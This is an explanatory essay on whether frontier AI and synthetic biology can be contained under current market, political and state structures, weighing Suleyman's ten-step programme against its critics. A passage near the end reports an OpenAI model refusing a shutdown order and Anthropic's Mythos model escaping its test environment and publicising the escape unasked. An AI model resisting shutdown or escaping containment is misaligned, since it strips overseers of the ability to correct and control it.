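# Can dangerous technology be contained within existing political and economic structures?

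## What does containing a technology mean, and what would have to change?

Containment is the ability to control or limit a technology, and to shut it down if necessary, at every stage from research to use. Debates about containment mostly concern two transformative technologies, those that could change society as much as industrialisation did. The first is advanced AI, especially frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general systems of the day, which a few companies build at very high cost. The second is synthetic biology, the design and writing of DNA.

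Many people who want these technologies contained agree on the measures: safety research, outside audits, slower development and treaties. They disagree about whether present institutions can deliver them. Some argue that a doctrine about markets, usually called neoliberalism, limits what governments will attempt and has to change first. Others argue that reform can begin now if enough of the public joins the debate and puts pressure on decision-makers. Some people think rivalry between states matters more than market doctrine or public pressure, and some see no need for containment.

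The best-known list of containment measures comes from *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business. The book's definition of containment, reprinted in *FROM THE PAGE* (Rowe, 2025), covers technologies "at any stage of their development or deployment" and in some circumstances includes stopping a technology from spreading in the first place. *Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024) adds that the aim is to keep technology safe and controlled rather than to stop it, and that only a few things, such as rogue malware or an engineered pathogen, should be sealed off completely.

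Containment can therefore mean either preventing a technology's spread or making its use safe, and Suleyman uses both meanings. He lists planes among the inventions that spread everywhere. Yet in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he calls aircraft a success of containment, thanks to "an extremely strict licensing regime". Both statements can be true only if a widespread technology counts as contained when people use it safely. This standard is much easier to meet than preventing spread, and a licensing agency can help meet it.

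### The ten steps

Suleyman pictures his steps as widening circles, from engineers at the centre to the public at the edge, and begins with technical safety. He wants a research effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, a law requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety, rigorous tests before release, and a reliable off switch. Governments and developers would both pay, and developers would also have to divert staff time from their next products. *Preparing for Launch*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, argues that a laboratory has some incentive to prevent misuse of its models, but that this incentive may be tiny compared with the damage the public would suffer, which is a reason not to leave the spending to developers.

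Second, companies would let outside auditors check that their safety measures work, partly by attacking the systems under controlled conditions. The companies would have to expose trade secrets, and a failed audit could delay a launch. Suleyman was already asking for outside scrutiny of the largest training runs in 2023, according to the posts collected in *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI Safety?*.

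The third step uses choke points in the supply chain to gain time. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, TSMC manufactures them and ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs, so governments with authority over a handful of firms could slow everyone else down. The suppliers would lose sales, users such as patients would wait longer for benefits, and a country that slowed its own laboratories might lose its lead. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

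In step four, critics should take jobs developing the technology, where they can build controls into a system from the start. They would give up some independence, and their employers would have to tolerate dissent. In step five, businesses should adopt legal forms that tie profit to a social purpose, even though this would reduce shareholders' returns. Suleyman told Heuer (2024), in *AI and society*, that such a change is "incredibly difficult to push within established companies". He spoke from his experience of the failed attempt to separate DeepMind from Google.

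Suleyman's sixth step is for governments to build technology themselves, hire people who understand it, keep records of the harm it does and license the most capable systems. He also wants heavier taxes on capital, including a tax on automation, to pay for welfare and retraining. Investors would bear much of that cost, taxpayers would fund the new staff, and small developers might struggle to afford a licence.

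For the seventh, alliances, he envisions a counterpart to the nuclear treaties and an international AI Audit Authority. Each government that joined would have to admit inspectors and forgo some advantages. The Institute for Progress has proposed a smaller start, with the United States using its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance.

It is less clear who is responsible for the last three steps. Engineers would have to create a culture of reporting failures openly, which would put their reputations at some risk and might expose them to lawsuits. Citizens would have to form movements that hold all the other actors to account, which takes time and attention. Finally, the parts of the programme would have to reinforce one another. Nobody has the authority to impose this, and every participant would sometimes have to compromise.

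The whole programme of containment also conflicts with the open exchange of research and software, as Suleyman admits. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment* quotes a passage about "real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders", which others may see, perhaps rightly, as American hegemony. Suleyman is unsure how to balance openness against containment, but he has concluded that complete openness would end in disaster.

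### Why "not possible" and "must be possible"

*The Coming Wave* opens with a chapter called "Containment Is Not Possible", and its penultimate chapter is "Containment Must Be Possible". The case for the first title is historical. Europe had one Gutenberg-style printing press in the 1440s, and some fifty years later it had about 1,000. Eight years after building his first car, Carl Benz had sold 69, and a little over a century later there were more than two billion internal combustion engines. Rulers and guilds tried to hold back the press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle, and Tokugawa Japan tried to keep out foreign technology. All failed in the long run. Suleyman counts nuclear weapons as only a "very partial and uneasy exception", given the accidents, near misses and thousands of warheads still deployed.

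He expects AI to be even harder to contain. It can be used for almost any purpose, it improves quickly, and it lets a small group do what once took an army. States want it for power, companies want it for profit, and researchers tend to publish their work.

Suleyman argues that containment has to work because he finds the alternatives unacceptable. As Jahangir (2024) summarises the argument in *Book review*, leaving the technologies alone risks engineered pandemics and automated war. Preventing these by watching everyone would produce an authoritarian state, and banning the technologies would bring stagnation.

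The argument by elimination shows at most that containment is desirable. Whether anyone can achieve it depends on the steps. The historical record is mainly evidence against trying to stop a technology from spreading, and Suleyman's own example of aircraft suggests that societies are better at making a widespread technology safe. That is less reassuring for a technology like engineered pathogens, because a single release might do far more damage than a few badly flown aircraft.

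### His position at Microsoft

Suleyman now leads a team at Microsoft that is trying to build the kind of system he warned about. Until late 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, barred Microsoft from independently pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) announced the team after that restriction ended, and said it would aim for AI that exceeds human ability. "Humanist" means that the systems should serve people, stay under their control, and mostly be limited to particular fields such as medical diagnosis or clean energy. Suleyman argues that narrower systems are easier to contain.

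In the same statement he separates containment, which means securing and controlling a system, from alignment, which means making it care enough about people not to harm them. He wants containment first, and in a post reproduced in *Microsoft AI CEO* he called alignment without containment "the equivalent of asking nicely". He conceded that nobody he had met could say how to guarantee the safety of a system that keeps improving itself. He also described a collective-action problem. Everyone would gain if all developers held back, but each has a reason not to, because developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster.

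In *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) asked Suleyman on the day of the announcement about David Sacks, the White House adviser who wanted faster development and less regulation. "David's totally right, we should accelerate," Suleyman replied, calling it critical for America and the West. He added that development had to stay within the limits of not causing harm. That qualification makes the remark consistent with the book in principle, but someone has to decide when the limit has been reached, and in November 2025 no federal law gave that decision to anyone outside the company.

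In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the draft requires models to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and to keep to their authorised scope. Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the code and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman* reports that Suleyman said the same month that he would not rule out slowing down if safety work fell behind. Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’* reports that he also defended regulation on television, comparing AI companies with carmakers, which have to answer for defective vehicles.

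Suleyman's use of "containment" has narrowed. In 2023 he meant something a whole society does, through taxes, treaties and mass movements as well as engineering. In the Microsoft documents it is largely a property of a model: how much autonomy it has, which tools it can reach, and whether people can switch it off. A company can provide much of that without any change in the institutions around it. Suleyman still uses the wider meaning when he says that every laboratory and every government must take part, and that meaning is the one that raises the political question.

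### The objection from Mitcham and Fuchs

In *AI's Wave* (2024), a review for *Issues in Science and Technology*, the philosopher of technology Carl Mitcham and his co-author Lukas Fuchs find the book's warnings compelling but many of its proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". Their main example is the proposed Apollo programme for safety. They draw on the economist Richard Nelson, who contrasted the United States' success in putting a man on the moon with its failure to raise its own poor out of poverty. The moon landing was very hard, but everybody could agree on what would count as success, and one agency could pursue it without first settling how Americans should live. Poverty has many disputed causes, and most remedies take something from somebody. Mitcham and Fuchs see an international AI safety programme as the same kind of problem as poverty. They call it a "wicked problem", the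 planners' term for a problem that people cannot agree on how to define.

They also object to Suleyman's "we", which he uses for himself, for engineers, for the West and for humanity. He admits that no group that can act as this "we" exists yet, and proposes to build one.

The objection damages some parts of the programme more than others. Part of the first step survives, because designing a working off switch, or a test that exposes a dangerous capability, is an engineering problem and looks more like the moon landing. Getting every developer in every country to adopt the result looks more like the problem of the ghetto. The objection weighs most heavily on alliances, movements and coherence, which all depend on people already acting together. It has less force against audits and export controls, which a single government can impose on firms within its reach. Mitcham and Fuchs concede that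 the proposals on government and treaties are "not so crazy", since lawmakers in Europe and the United States had begun to act on them, but they doubt that either place could lead the world.

Partial remedies can still help with a wicked problem. Suleyman himself says that containment never ends, so the review weakens the Apollo comparison more than the steps. The review's argument is also about plausibility, which only the record of actual attempts can settle.

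### Four existing structures

Whether the steps fit within "the system" depends on what the system is. The phrase combines four structures that can vary separately: neoliberal market doctrine, private ownership for profit, elected government as it now works, and a world of rival sovereign states. The Soviet Union had neither the market doctrine nor private ownership of industry, but it still raced the United States to build nuclear weapons. After 1945, Western European governments regulated heavily and owned whole industries, while most firms stayed private.

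Neoliberal market doctrine holds that government's main task is to create and support markets and otherwise not to interfere in them. Friedrich Hayek made the best argument for it in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". The knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, who know which machine is idle or which supplier is late, and no planning office could gather it in time. Prices make gathering it unnecessary. If a source of tin fails, the price rises and users all over the world economise on tin, though hardly any of them know why. On this view, a market processes information, and an official who overrides a price discards some of that information.

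In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted some government limits on dangerous products, such as restrictions on poisonous substances. He also granted that prices fail when harm falls on people outside a transaction, as with factory smoke. The risk of an AI catastrophe fits that description, since most of the people who would suffer from it have no part in buying or selling the AI.

Critics focus more on what governments have done under the doctrine's influence. In *A Brief History of Neoliberalism* (2005), the geographer David Harvey describes the theory much as Hayek might. In this theory, the state protects markets but otherwise stays out of them, because it cannot know enough to improve on prices and because interest groups would distort its interventions. Harvey argues that in practice the policies restored the power of the wealthy. The historian of economics Philip Mirowski objects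 to the premise that a market draws on more knowledge than any person or public body has, because it leaves voters little standing to overrule the result. Hayek's text allows for a well-argued safety rule, but the political habit that critics describe puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the rule, which is hard to meet when the worst harms have not yet happened.

The other three structures are private ownership for profit, elected government and state sovereignty. Under private ownership, investors own the companies and managers answer to them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) noted that private companies were developing powerful AI with very little government oversight. Elected government as it now works means short terms, costly campaigns and legislatures with few technical staff. Under state sovereignty, no higher authority can hold states to an agreement.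 Reform within the structure means new laws, taxes, agencies or treaties that leave ownership, elections and sovereignty in place, while structural change alters one of the four structures.

Mandatory outside audits show why the distinction matters. A law requiring every developer of frontier AI to admit inspectors before releasing a model would leave private ownership intact. Listed companies in the United States have had to submit their accounts to outside auditors since the 1930s, and their shareholders still collect the profits. But believers in the market doctrine would have a reason to object to the law, because an official would decide whether a product could be sold before customers had a chance to judge it.

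Voluntary audits avoid that objection. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes President Trump's executive order on frontier models, which set up an evaluation scheme that companies can decline to join. Amodei has promised independent evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, and Suleyman wants laboratories to disclose their models' capabilities to "responsible third parties". Interviewed for *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), Suleyman listed unsettled questions, including who would count as neutral and what an embedded evaluator would do. A company can also withdraw what it has volunteered. If governments wrote compulsory audits into a treaty, the main obstacle would change again, because each state would have to let foreigners inspect some of its most valuable laboratories.

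The first serious obstacle would probably be private ownership for four of the ten steps, market doctrine for two, elected government for two, and rival states for two. Several steps face more than one obstacle, so this sorting is a matter of judgement.

| Step | Structure most likely to obstruct it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical safety | Private ownership | The company pays and the public gets most of the benefit |
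| 2. Audits | Market doctrine | Compulsory inspection puts an official's judgement before the customer's |
| 3. Choke points | Rival states | A country that slows down fears that others will overtake it |
| 4. Makers | Private ownership | Employers choose which critics to hire and whether to listen |
| 5. Businesses | Private ownership | Investors give up returns |
| 6. Government | Market doctrine | Licences, public technology and taxes on capital all widen the state's role |
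| 7. Alliances | Rival states | No higher authority can enforce a treaty |
| 8. Culture | Private ownership | Openness about failure exposes secrets and invites lawsuits |
| 9. Movements | Elected government | Public concern has to compete with organised interests between elections |
| 10. Coherence | Elected government | Agencies divide the work, and a new administration can undo it |

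## Why might neoliberal market doctrine have to change first?

Market doctrine looks like the first serious obstacle to two of Suleyman's ten steps, compulsory audits and a larger role for government. Several critics of neoliberalism make a much bigger claim. They think the doctrine would defeat almost any attempt at containment, because it limits what governments are willing to do and leaves companies to compete without restraint. Put together, their argument runs roughly like this:

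1. Containing advanced AI means stopping companies from building or selling some things that would make money.
2. Under neoliberal market doctrine, governments should not do this, because their job is to support markets and leave the results alone.
3. Governments in the countries that build frontier AI follow the doctrine closely enough to reject such limits or weaken them.
4. Without limits, competition rewards the firms that grow fastest, whatever happens to people, and AI makes this effect much stronger.
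5. Modest reforms will not last, because the same competition wears them down.
6. The doctrine therefore has to change before containment can work.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second overstates Hayek's position, since he accepted restrictions on poisons, but it fits the political habit that Harvey and Mirowski criticize. Most of the dispute is over whether governments are so constrained and whether competition would undo any limits they set.

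### Pueyo's thought experiment

Most writing about superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at almost everything, describes a technical failure: the developers give the system the wrong goal, or its goal changes, and it turns out to be hostile. Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist at the University of Barcelona, assumed instead that the engineers had succeeded in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018). In his thought experiment, a superintelligence pursues its intended goals in an economy where politics hardly limits markets, and people still fare very badly.

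Pueyo's explanation resembles natural selection. Economists of several schools hold that firms in capitalist markets tend to grow as fast as they can. This tendency does not depend on whether managers want growth, because firms that grow faster gradually take over more of the economy. Managers' wishes matter even less once companies leave decisions to software. Pueyo quotes a 2015 review in *Science* on the effort to build *machina economicus*, a machine version of the perfectly rational agent in economic theory. Firms whose machines put growth first will outgrow the others, even if nobody gives the machines a harmful goal.

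Growth costs money, and Pueyo follows economists who believe that it depends critically on retained earnings, the profit that a firm keeps instead of paying out. For all the firms in an economy together, he writes:

RE = F(R, L, K) − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

The terms mean the following:

- **RE** is the total that firms retain in a given period.
- **F** is total output. It depends on natural resources (R), labour (L) and capital (K), which includes intelligent machines. The state of the environment also affects it, and Pueyo marks this with a subscript E.
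- **w·L** is the wage bill. There are many kinds of work, so w is a list of wages and L a list of amounts of labour. Multiplying each wage by the matching amount and adding the results gives the bill.
- **i·K** is what firms pay households for the use of capital, as dividends and interest.
- **δ·K** is depreciation, the value that capital loses as it wears out or becomes obsolete.
- **g** is the tax that firms pay to governments, minus what they get back.

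Wages, dividends and taxes are income for workers, owners and the public, but they reduce what a firm has left to invest, so a firm that can cut them has an advantage.

Automation threatens wages because a firm that needs no workers saves its entire wage bill. Pueyo is less certain than many writers that human work would disappear. He argues that people might remain cheaper for some tasks, because human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while most machines use materials that are running out. He still expects workers' pay to fall. AI already runs targeted advertising, and he cites Molinari and Turino's finding that advertising makes people want to consume more, which leads to longer hours and lower wages. At the extreme, people would be addicted to both consumption and work, and wages would fall to the minimum a worker needs to survive, or to zero if machines did everything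 more cheaply.

Owners fare no better, because a firm that pays dividends has less to invest than a non-profit or a firm owned only by other firms. Pueyo expects firms that pay nothing to households to outcompete the rest, which would bring i down to zero. Owners have been useful to the economy because they decide where capital goes, but he notes that automated systems already determined between half and two thirds of American share trading.

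Taxes come out of the same earnings, so firms also gain by shrinking taxes. Pueyo does not expect taxes to vanish, however. Governments would still serve markets, and would still watch and coerce people, using better technology. The tax level would depend on what governments could negotiate with firms.

Pueyo argues that the rebound effect would harm the natural world as well, even though a superintelligence would waste very little. When firms learn to make something with fewer resources, it becomes cheaper, so they make more of it and may use more resources in total than before.

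### Two invented firms

The equation adds all firms together, and the dividends and interest they pay one another cancel out, so it cannot show one firm displacing another. A hypothetical example can. Two firms each produce 100 a year with capital of 200, and each loses 10 to depreciation. One pays out 80 in wages, capital income and taxes, and the other pays out 40. Both invest everything they retain, and their output, depreciation and payments grow in proportion to their capital.

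| | High-paying firm | Low-paying firm |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 |
| Depreciation | 10 | 10 |
| Wages, capital income and taxes | 80 | 40 |
| Retained earnings | 10 | 50 |
| Yearly growth of capital | 10/200 = 5% | 50/200 = 25% |
| Capital after ten years | 200 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 326 | 200 × 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 1,863 |

After ten years the low-paying firm holds 85% of the two firms' combined capital. It has broken no law and has not set out to harm anyone. The share of the firms' output that goes to workers, owners and governments has fallen from 60% to 46%, and if nothing changed it would keep falling towards 40%. A third firm that paid out only 20% would lower it further.

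One point against Pueyo is that, in the same figures, total payments to people and governments rise from 120 to about 503 because the whole economy has grown so much. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point about an astronomically rich economy, where even a tiny share of income could be a fortune. Pueyo answers that what matters is what the income buys. If growth came mostly from virtual goods while food stayed scarce, firms might outbid people for land and energy. He mentions the role of biofuels in recent famines.

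The example also assumes the low-paying firm can keep its workers and sell nine times as much as before. If every firm cut its payments, households would have little to spend. Pueyo answers that firms would sell to one another, so nearly all demand would come from their own investment and production would serve no purpose. He admits he does not know whether an economy in which every firm maximises its own growth would grow fastest overall.

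### The missing regulation

Pueyo openly removes nearly all social and political limits on markets from his scenario. This simplification is a reasonable way to study a mechanism, but the limits he removes are the ones reformers want to introduce. If a law made both invented firms pay out at least 80, each would retain 10 and grow by 5% a year, so neither could gain an advantage by paying less. The thought experiment therefore gives a good reason to limit markets, but it cannot show that governments are unable to do so. A supporter of ordinary reform could use it to argue for minimum wages and corporate taxes.

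Pueyo expects this objection and names three obstacles to combining markets with regulation. First, globalisation has moved power from governments to markets, a shift that becomes harder to reverse as people come to depend on computers everywhere. Second, it may be impossible to write good rules for software, because it is much more varied than the materials in a nuclear weapon. Third, in ecological terms, people who lived off the profits of firms more intelligent than themselves would resemble parasites, which usually survive by breeding quickly, a strategy that would not help shareholders.

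The worry about globalisation is serious, but it needs evidence about real governments, which the equation doesn't provide. Pueyo relies on a 2015 interview to argue that rules are hard to write. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said he knew of no large movement for regulating AI. The European Union has since passed an AI Act, so legislators can write rules, whatever their quality. The comparison with parasites leaves out the law. Shareholders receive dividends partly because courts enforce their rights, and protecting property is one of the few tasks that neoliberals firmly assign to the state.

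A footnote by Pueyo also weakens the claim that the doctrine has to change first. He writes that, judging by a 1966 essay by Hayek, a ban on certain features of AI systems seems to be one of the few regulations neoliberals could accept. If Pueyo is right, a committed neoliberal government could outlaw the most dangerous designs without changing its views on markets.

### Morozov's three biases

Pueyo describes an imagined future, but Evgeny Morozov, who writes about technology and politics, argued in *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the doctrine was already distorting how people think about AI. The essay appeared in the *New York Times* a month after more than 350 executives and researchers signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Morozov thought the real risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) were political, and that making the machines obedient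 would not remove them. He used "AGI-ism" to mean the belief that AGI is inevitable and, once safe, good for everybody. In his view, this belief repeats three biases of neoliberalism.

The market bias is the assumption that private companies do better than public bodies. Uber once appealed to cities by offering rides cheap enough to substitute for public transport, while investors covered its losses and waited for self-driving cars. When the cars did not arrive in time and the investors wanted returns, Uber raised its prices, stranding the people who had come to rely on it. Morozov expected AI companies to do the same, offering cheap services at first and charging steep prices once public agencies depended on them. This dependence matters for containment more directly than he says, because a hospital or police force that cannot work without a company's system cannot easily switch it off.

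Morozov's mechanism contradicts Pueyo's in one respect. Pueyo's firms grow on their own earnings and gradually stop paying their owners. Morozov points out that OpenAI had taken billions from Microsoft and had considered raising another $100 billion, and that investors would want all of this money back with a profit. In 2023, at least, a leading AI company was under pressure from its owners, whom Pueyo expects to disappear.

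The adaptation bias is the preference for helping people cope with a bad situation over changing it. Morozov's example is a 2017 scheme in Chicago that rewarded passengers for avoiding a crowded subway line at busy times. Its creators thought it would be too hard to raise the money for a better service. Morozov sees the same attitude in a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman was nervous about how fast institutions could adapt, and gave this as a reason to release AI systems early, while the systems were still weak. Early release gives institutions time to prepare, but on Altman's account they are expected to adjust to the technology, while the company still decides whether to release it.

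The efficiency bias puts efficiency ahead of justice and other social concerns. Morozov traces it to "The Problem of Social Cost", a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase, which he reads as advice that a polluting factory and its victims should bargain over compensation and stay out of court. This is a little unfair to Coase, because much of the article covers cases where bargaining costs too much to happen, so the law's decision about who is liable matters a great deal. An AI catastrophe would be such a case, because a developer cannot negotiate in advance with several billion possible victims.

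Morozov wanted a Manhattan Project for culture and education instead of the one for AI safety that others had proposed. His remedy has little to do with containment in Suleyman's sense. A year later, in an essay that appears as Conffab's *Can AI Break Out of Panglossian Neoliberalism?* (2024), he described the belief that only the market can provide technology's infrastructure. Making technology serve people's freedom takes a "radical political project", according to a line that a respondent quotes in Boston Review. Such a project goes well beyond changing what governments believe about markets.

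### Replies from Donway and Baker

Walter Donway, who defends free markets in an article for Econlib, objects that Morozov judges a whole economic system by a few recent companies. He argues that markets do more than help people adapt, because private enterprise has also produced modern transport, medicines, housing and the best food supply in history. He blames the 2008 financial crisis on cheap money and government-sponsored mortgage agencies, neither of which neoliberals had asked for. He also sees no evidence that AI developers are more neoliberal than other business people, and says Silicon Valley is better known for its cosy relations with politicians.

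Donway is right that the examples of Uber and the Chicago subway cannot support a general conclusion about markets. His most important claim is that in a free market no company can force its technology on anyone, since it can only offer a product at a price. This answers Morozov's worry about public agencies fairly well, because an agency can refuse a contract, at least until it depends on the supplier. The claim does not apply to the victims of an engineered virus, who fall under Hayek's own exception for harm to people outside a transaction.

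In *New York Times Demands Caricatures in Talking About AI*, the economist Dean Baker criticizes Morozov on different grounds. He thinks the choice between market and government is false because governments write the rules of every market. They decide how long a patent lasts, what it covers, and who pays when a product hurts somebody. In the United States, the government also protects internet platforms from most lawsuits over what users post. A country that changed these rules would still have a market economy, but very different people and companies would profit from it.

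Baker suggests that governments could fund AI research on condition that anyone may use the results, or exclude AI from patent law. They could also make developers liable for any harm their systems cause, even when customers misuse them. He rejects the idea that the present economy puts efficiency first, and cites the enormous volume of share trading as waste. He argues that the rich have arranged the rules to their own advantage, and that critics like Morozov help them by accepting that the result is simply how markets work.

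If Baker is right, governments can act without a new economic system, but they have to stop treating the existing rules as natural. His suggestion to publish all research would take power from a few rich companies, but it would also give dangerous techniques to anyone who could use them, which is the spread that Suleyman wants to prevent. His other suggestion, making companies liable for the damage they cause, would help containment. Suppose that releasing a system would earn a company $100 million and carried a one in a thousand chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so a company that had to pay for it would hold the system back.

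In the same example, liability would not deter a company with assets of $50 billion. The company cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $50 million and it still gains by going ahead. For the largest risks, somebody outside the company would have to inspect the system before release or require insurance. Both measures are reforms within the existing structure, but they involve more government than believers in the market doctrine like.

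### Is the economy itself misaligned?

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) connect Pueyo's worry to AI alignment research in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that companies working in an economy that does not serve human wellbeing or protect the environment are unlikely to build AI systems that do, and they call this the economic alignment problem. They work in post-growth economics, which rejects rising output as the main goal of rich countries, and they cite Pueyo as one of the very few who had linked the field to AI before them.

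They divide the problem into five parts, beginning with speed. From 2019 to 2025, the length of the tasks that AI models could complete with 80% reliability doubled about every seven months, so it more than tripled each year, while laws and institutions change slowly. They interpret this loosely when they say that models became three times as capable each year, since the figure measures only the length of tasks. They also concede that the trend may not hold for real work.

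Another part is the absence of restraint, which they blame on effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement whose supporters want technology to develop as fast as possible and trust free markets to direct it. O'Neill and colleagues find this trust in markets more worrying than the faith in technology. They add that explosive growth would overwhelm any efficiency gains, as in Pueyo's rebound effect.

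On jobs, they quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who expects companies to replace workers and make a few people much richer. "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system," he said. On meaning, their last concern, they compared job satisfaction in 417 occupations with two estimates of how easily machines could do the work. In the 2013 estimate, the most exposed jobs tended to be the least satisfying. In the 2023 estimate, which accounts for language models, this pattern weakened or reversed, and teachers, therapists and senior executives were among those at risk.

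Each of these concerns is plausible, but the central link, between an economy's pursuit of growth and the goals of its AI, is weak. O'Neill and colleagues write that in an economy devoted to endless growth, people would be training AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal. But companies train models to predict text, follow instructions and complete tasks, not to increase national output. Profit does influence which tasks they choose and how long they spend on safety. Pueyo's selection among firms would better explain how an economy's priorities shape its AI, but O'Neill and colleagues do not develop such an explanation.

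Their criticism also extends beyond market doctrine. If growth is the problem, replacing the doctrine would not be enough. Soviet planners pursued growth without markets, and a government today could abandon neoliberalism, take over its country's AI laboratories and develop the technology just as aggressively.

They think AGI might remove one old objection to economic planning on which the doctrine partly rests, that no office could perform the calculations. But faster calculation would not answer Hayek's objection, which was that planners cannot gather the scattered knowledge in the first place. AI systems that observed every workshop and warehouse might gather much of it, but a government that ran them would have surveillance powers that Suleyman also wants to avoid.

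### Market assumptions in AI law

If neoliberal doctrine controlled governments as fully as the argument requires, they would write few AI laws, or weak ones. In *AI Policy for Whom?*, Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) see the doctrine in existing rules that treat citizens as rational individuals who can look after their own interests. European data protection law, for instance, relies heavily on consent, although few people can understand what an AI system will do with their data, and one person's consent can expose others who resemble them. They also see the doctrine in the use of fines, which is based on the assumption that companies will behave once misconduct becomes expensive. They argue that a fine is often a minor cost of business for very large firms.

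Consent protects people even less well from catastrophe than from the misuse of data, because no user can accept a risk on behalf of the whole population. But the EU's AI Act does require developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce dangers to the public, so Ericson and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the Act has no framework for systemic risks. They also find neoliberal concepts almost everywhere, including in China. If the doctrine is present in every legal system, it cannot explain why some governments regulate AI more strictly than others.

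Their proposals are milder than their language. They call for an openly anti-capitalist policy that would "confront, rather than accommodate, capitalist interests", but their recommendations include suspending harmful systems, excluding offenders from public contracts, limiting lobbying and funding public computing. They acknowledge that such measures are common in other areas of public policy and that people don't have to be socialists to support them, since Adam Smith and John Maynard Keynes also wanted the state to restrain the worst excesses of capitalism. These concessions count against the claim that the doctrine has to change first, because governments have adopted similar measures elsewhere while the doctrine was influential.

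Some American conservatives have reached a similar position without rejecting capitalism. In *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, called the libertarian policy of doing nothing a gamble. He argued that markets need rules to last, and that conservatives have always passed laws to protect families, wages and national security. He compared AI with social media, where regulators waited until a few companies were entrenched and the harm was hard to reverse. He wanted targeted rules on transparency, accountability and fair access, not heavy regulation.

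Thayer's essay shows that people can give up absolute trust in markets on this one subject while keeping most of their other economic beliefs. A majority for compulsory audits might include many such people, whereas an explicitly anti-capitalist programme would probably lose their support. But one essay does not show what a party will vote for, and Thayer's rules would fall far short of Suleyman's programme.

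### The view that containment is not needed

All these critics agree that AI needs more control than markets provide. Others reject that premise, for two different reasons. Some expect very powerful AI and trust the market to steer it well. According to Pueyo, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that an open free-market system gives the best chance of aligning AI with human interests. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Morozov quotes, wrote that AI "is owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". Donway argues that people have feared new machines since the Luddites smashed textile equipment, but that on the whole the machines made life better.

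The optimists have a good case for ordinary products. If a chatbot gives bad answers, customers leave and its maker fixes it or loses money, and no official has to decide what a good answer is. This process works only when mistakes are survivable and mainly hurt the buyer. It gives a company much less reason to prevent a rare disaster whose victims are not its customers. The good record of earlier machines, such as looms, is also only partly reassuring, because they could not act on their own.

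Other critics think the fear itself is mistaken. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance in the subtitle of his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2025), he argues that every problem people attribute to AI arose earlier, as the internet and other forms of computing developed. On this view, AI is one part of a much larger digital economy, and governing AI can't be clearly separated from governing that economy. He concludes that many plans to govern AI either could not work or would need "extraordinary centralizations of power" that might backfire on their supporters.

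His warning about power deserves attention even from people who expect superintelligence. A body that can license models and shut down data centres can also favour some companies and silence others. The claim that there are no new problems is harder to defend in 2026. Thayer cites an experiment in which an OpenAI model refused to shut down when ordered to. He also cites Anthropic's account of its Mythos model, which escaped from its test environment and then, without being asked, posted details of the escape on public websites. Computer viruses escaped from laboratories long before, but they followed instructions that a person had written.

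Many researchers also take the danger seriously. In a large 2023 survey of computer scientists, which O'Neill and colleagues cite, about two thirds thought advanced AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, yet 38% put the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction at 10% or more. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they make it hard to dismiss containment altogether. Someone who thinks the chance is only 1% could still support outside audits, which are a small burden compared with the possible loss, while rejecting a worldwide system of surveillance.

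### Who would change the doctrine?

Pueyo wants to replace an economy that rewards growth and self-interest with one that promotes cooperation and a sense of what is enough. In his account, this would come through a broad social consensus, not through a revolution or a victory of the poor over the rich. He argues that the most powerful people have as much to fear as everyone else, because selection would eventually replace senior managers and stop payments to owners. Social movements could help them understand this. A few members of the elite would be persuaded first, and others would follow.

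His optimism depends on the weakest part of the thought experiment. If courts kept enforcing shareholders' rights, owners might profit greatly from advanced AI while workers lost their wages, and the shared interest would disappear. Hinton expects something like this. Ericson and colleagues also assume a lasting conflict between companies and the public, which is why they speak of confrontation.

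Some powerful people are already alarmed about AI. In July 2026, Amodei signed a request for tools to slow it down. But the signatories did not propose giving up economic growth or private ownership, which suggests that a consensus on limiting a particular technology can form well before any consensus on the economy.

Pueyo also argues that the transformation has to come before a point of no return, which he thinks could arrive well before superintelligence does. A government that waited for a new economic doctrine before requiring audits might therefore achieve both too late. Like Pueyo, supporters of reform through public dialogue rely on persuading people of every class, but they differ from him on how much the public has to agree on before a government can usefully act.

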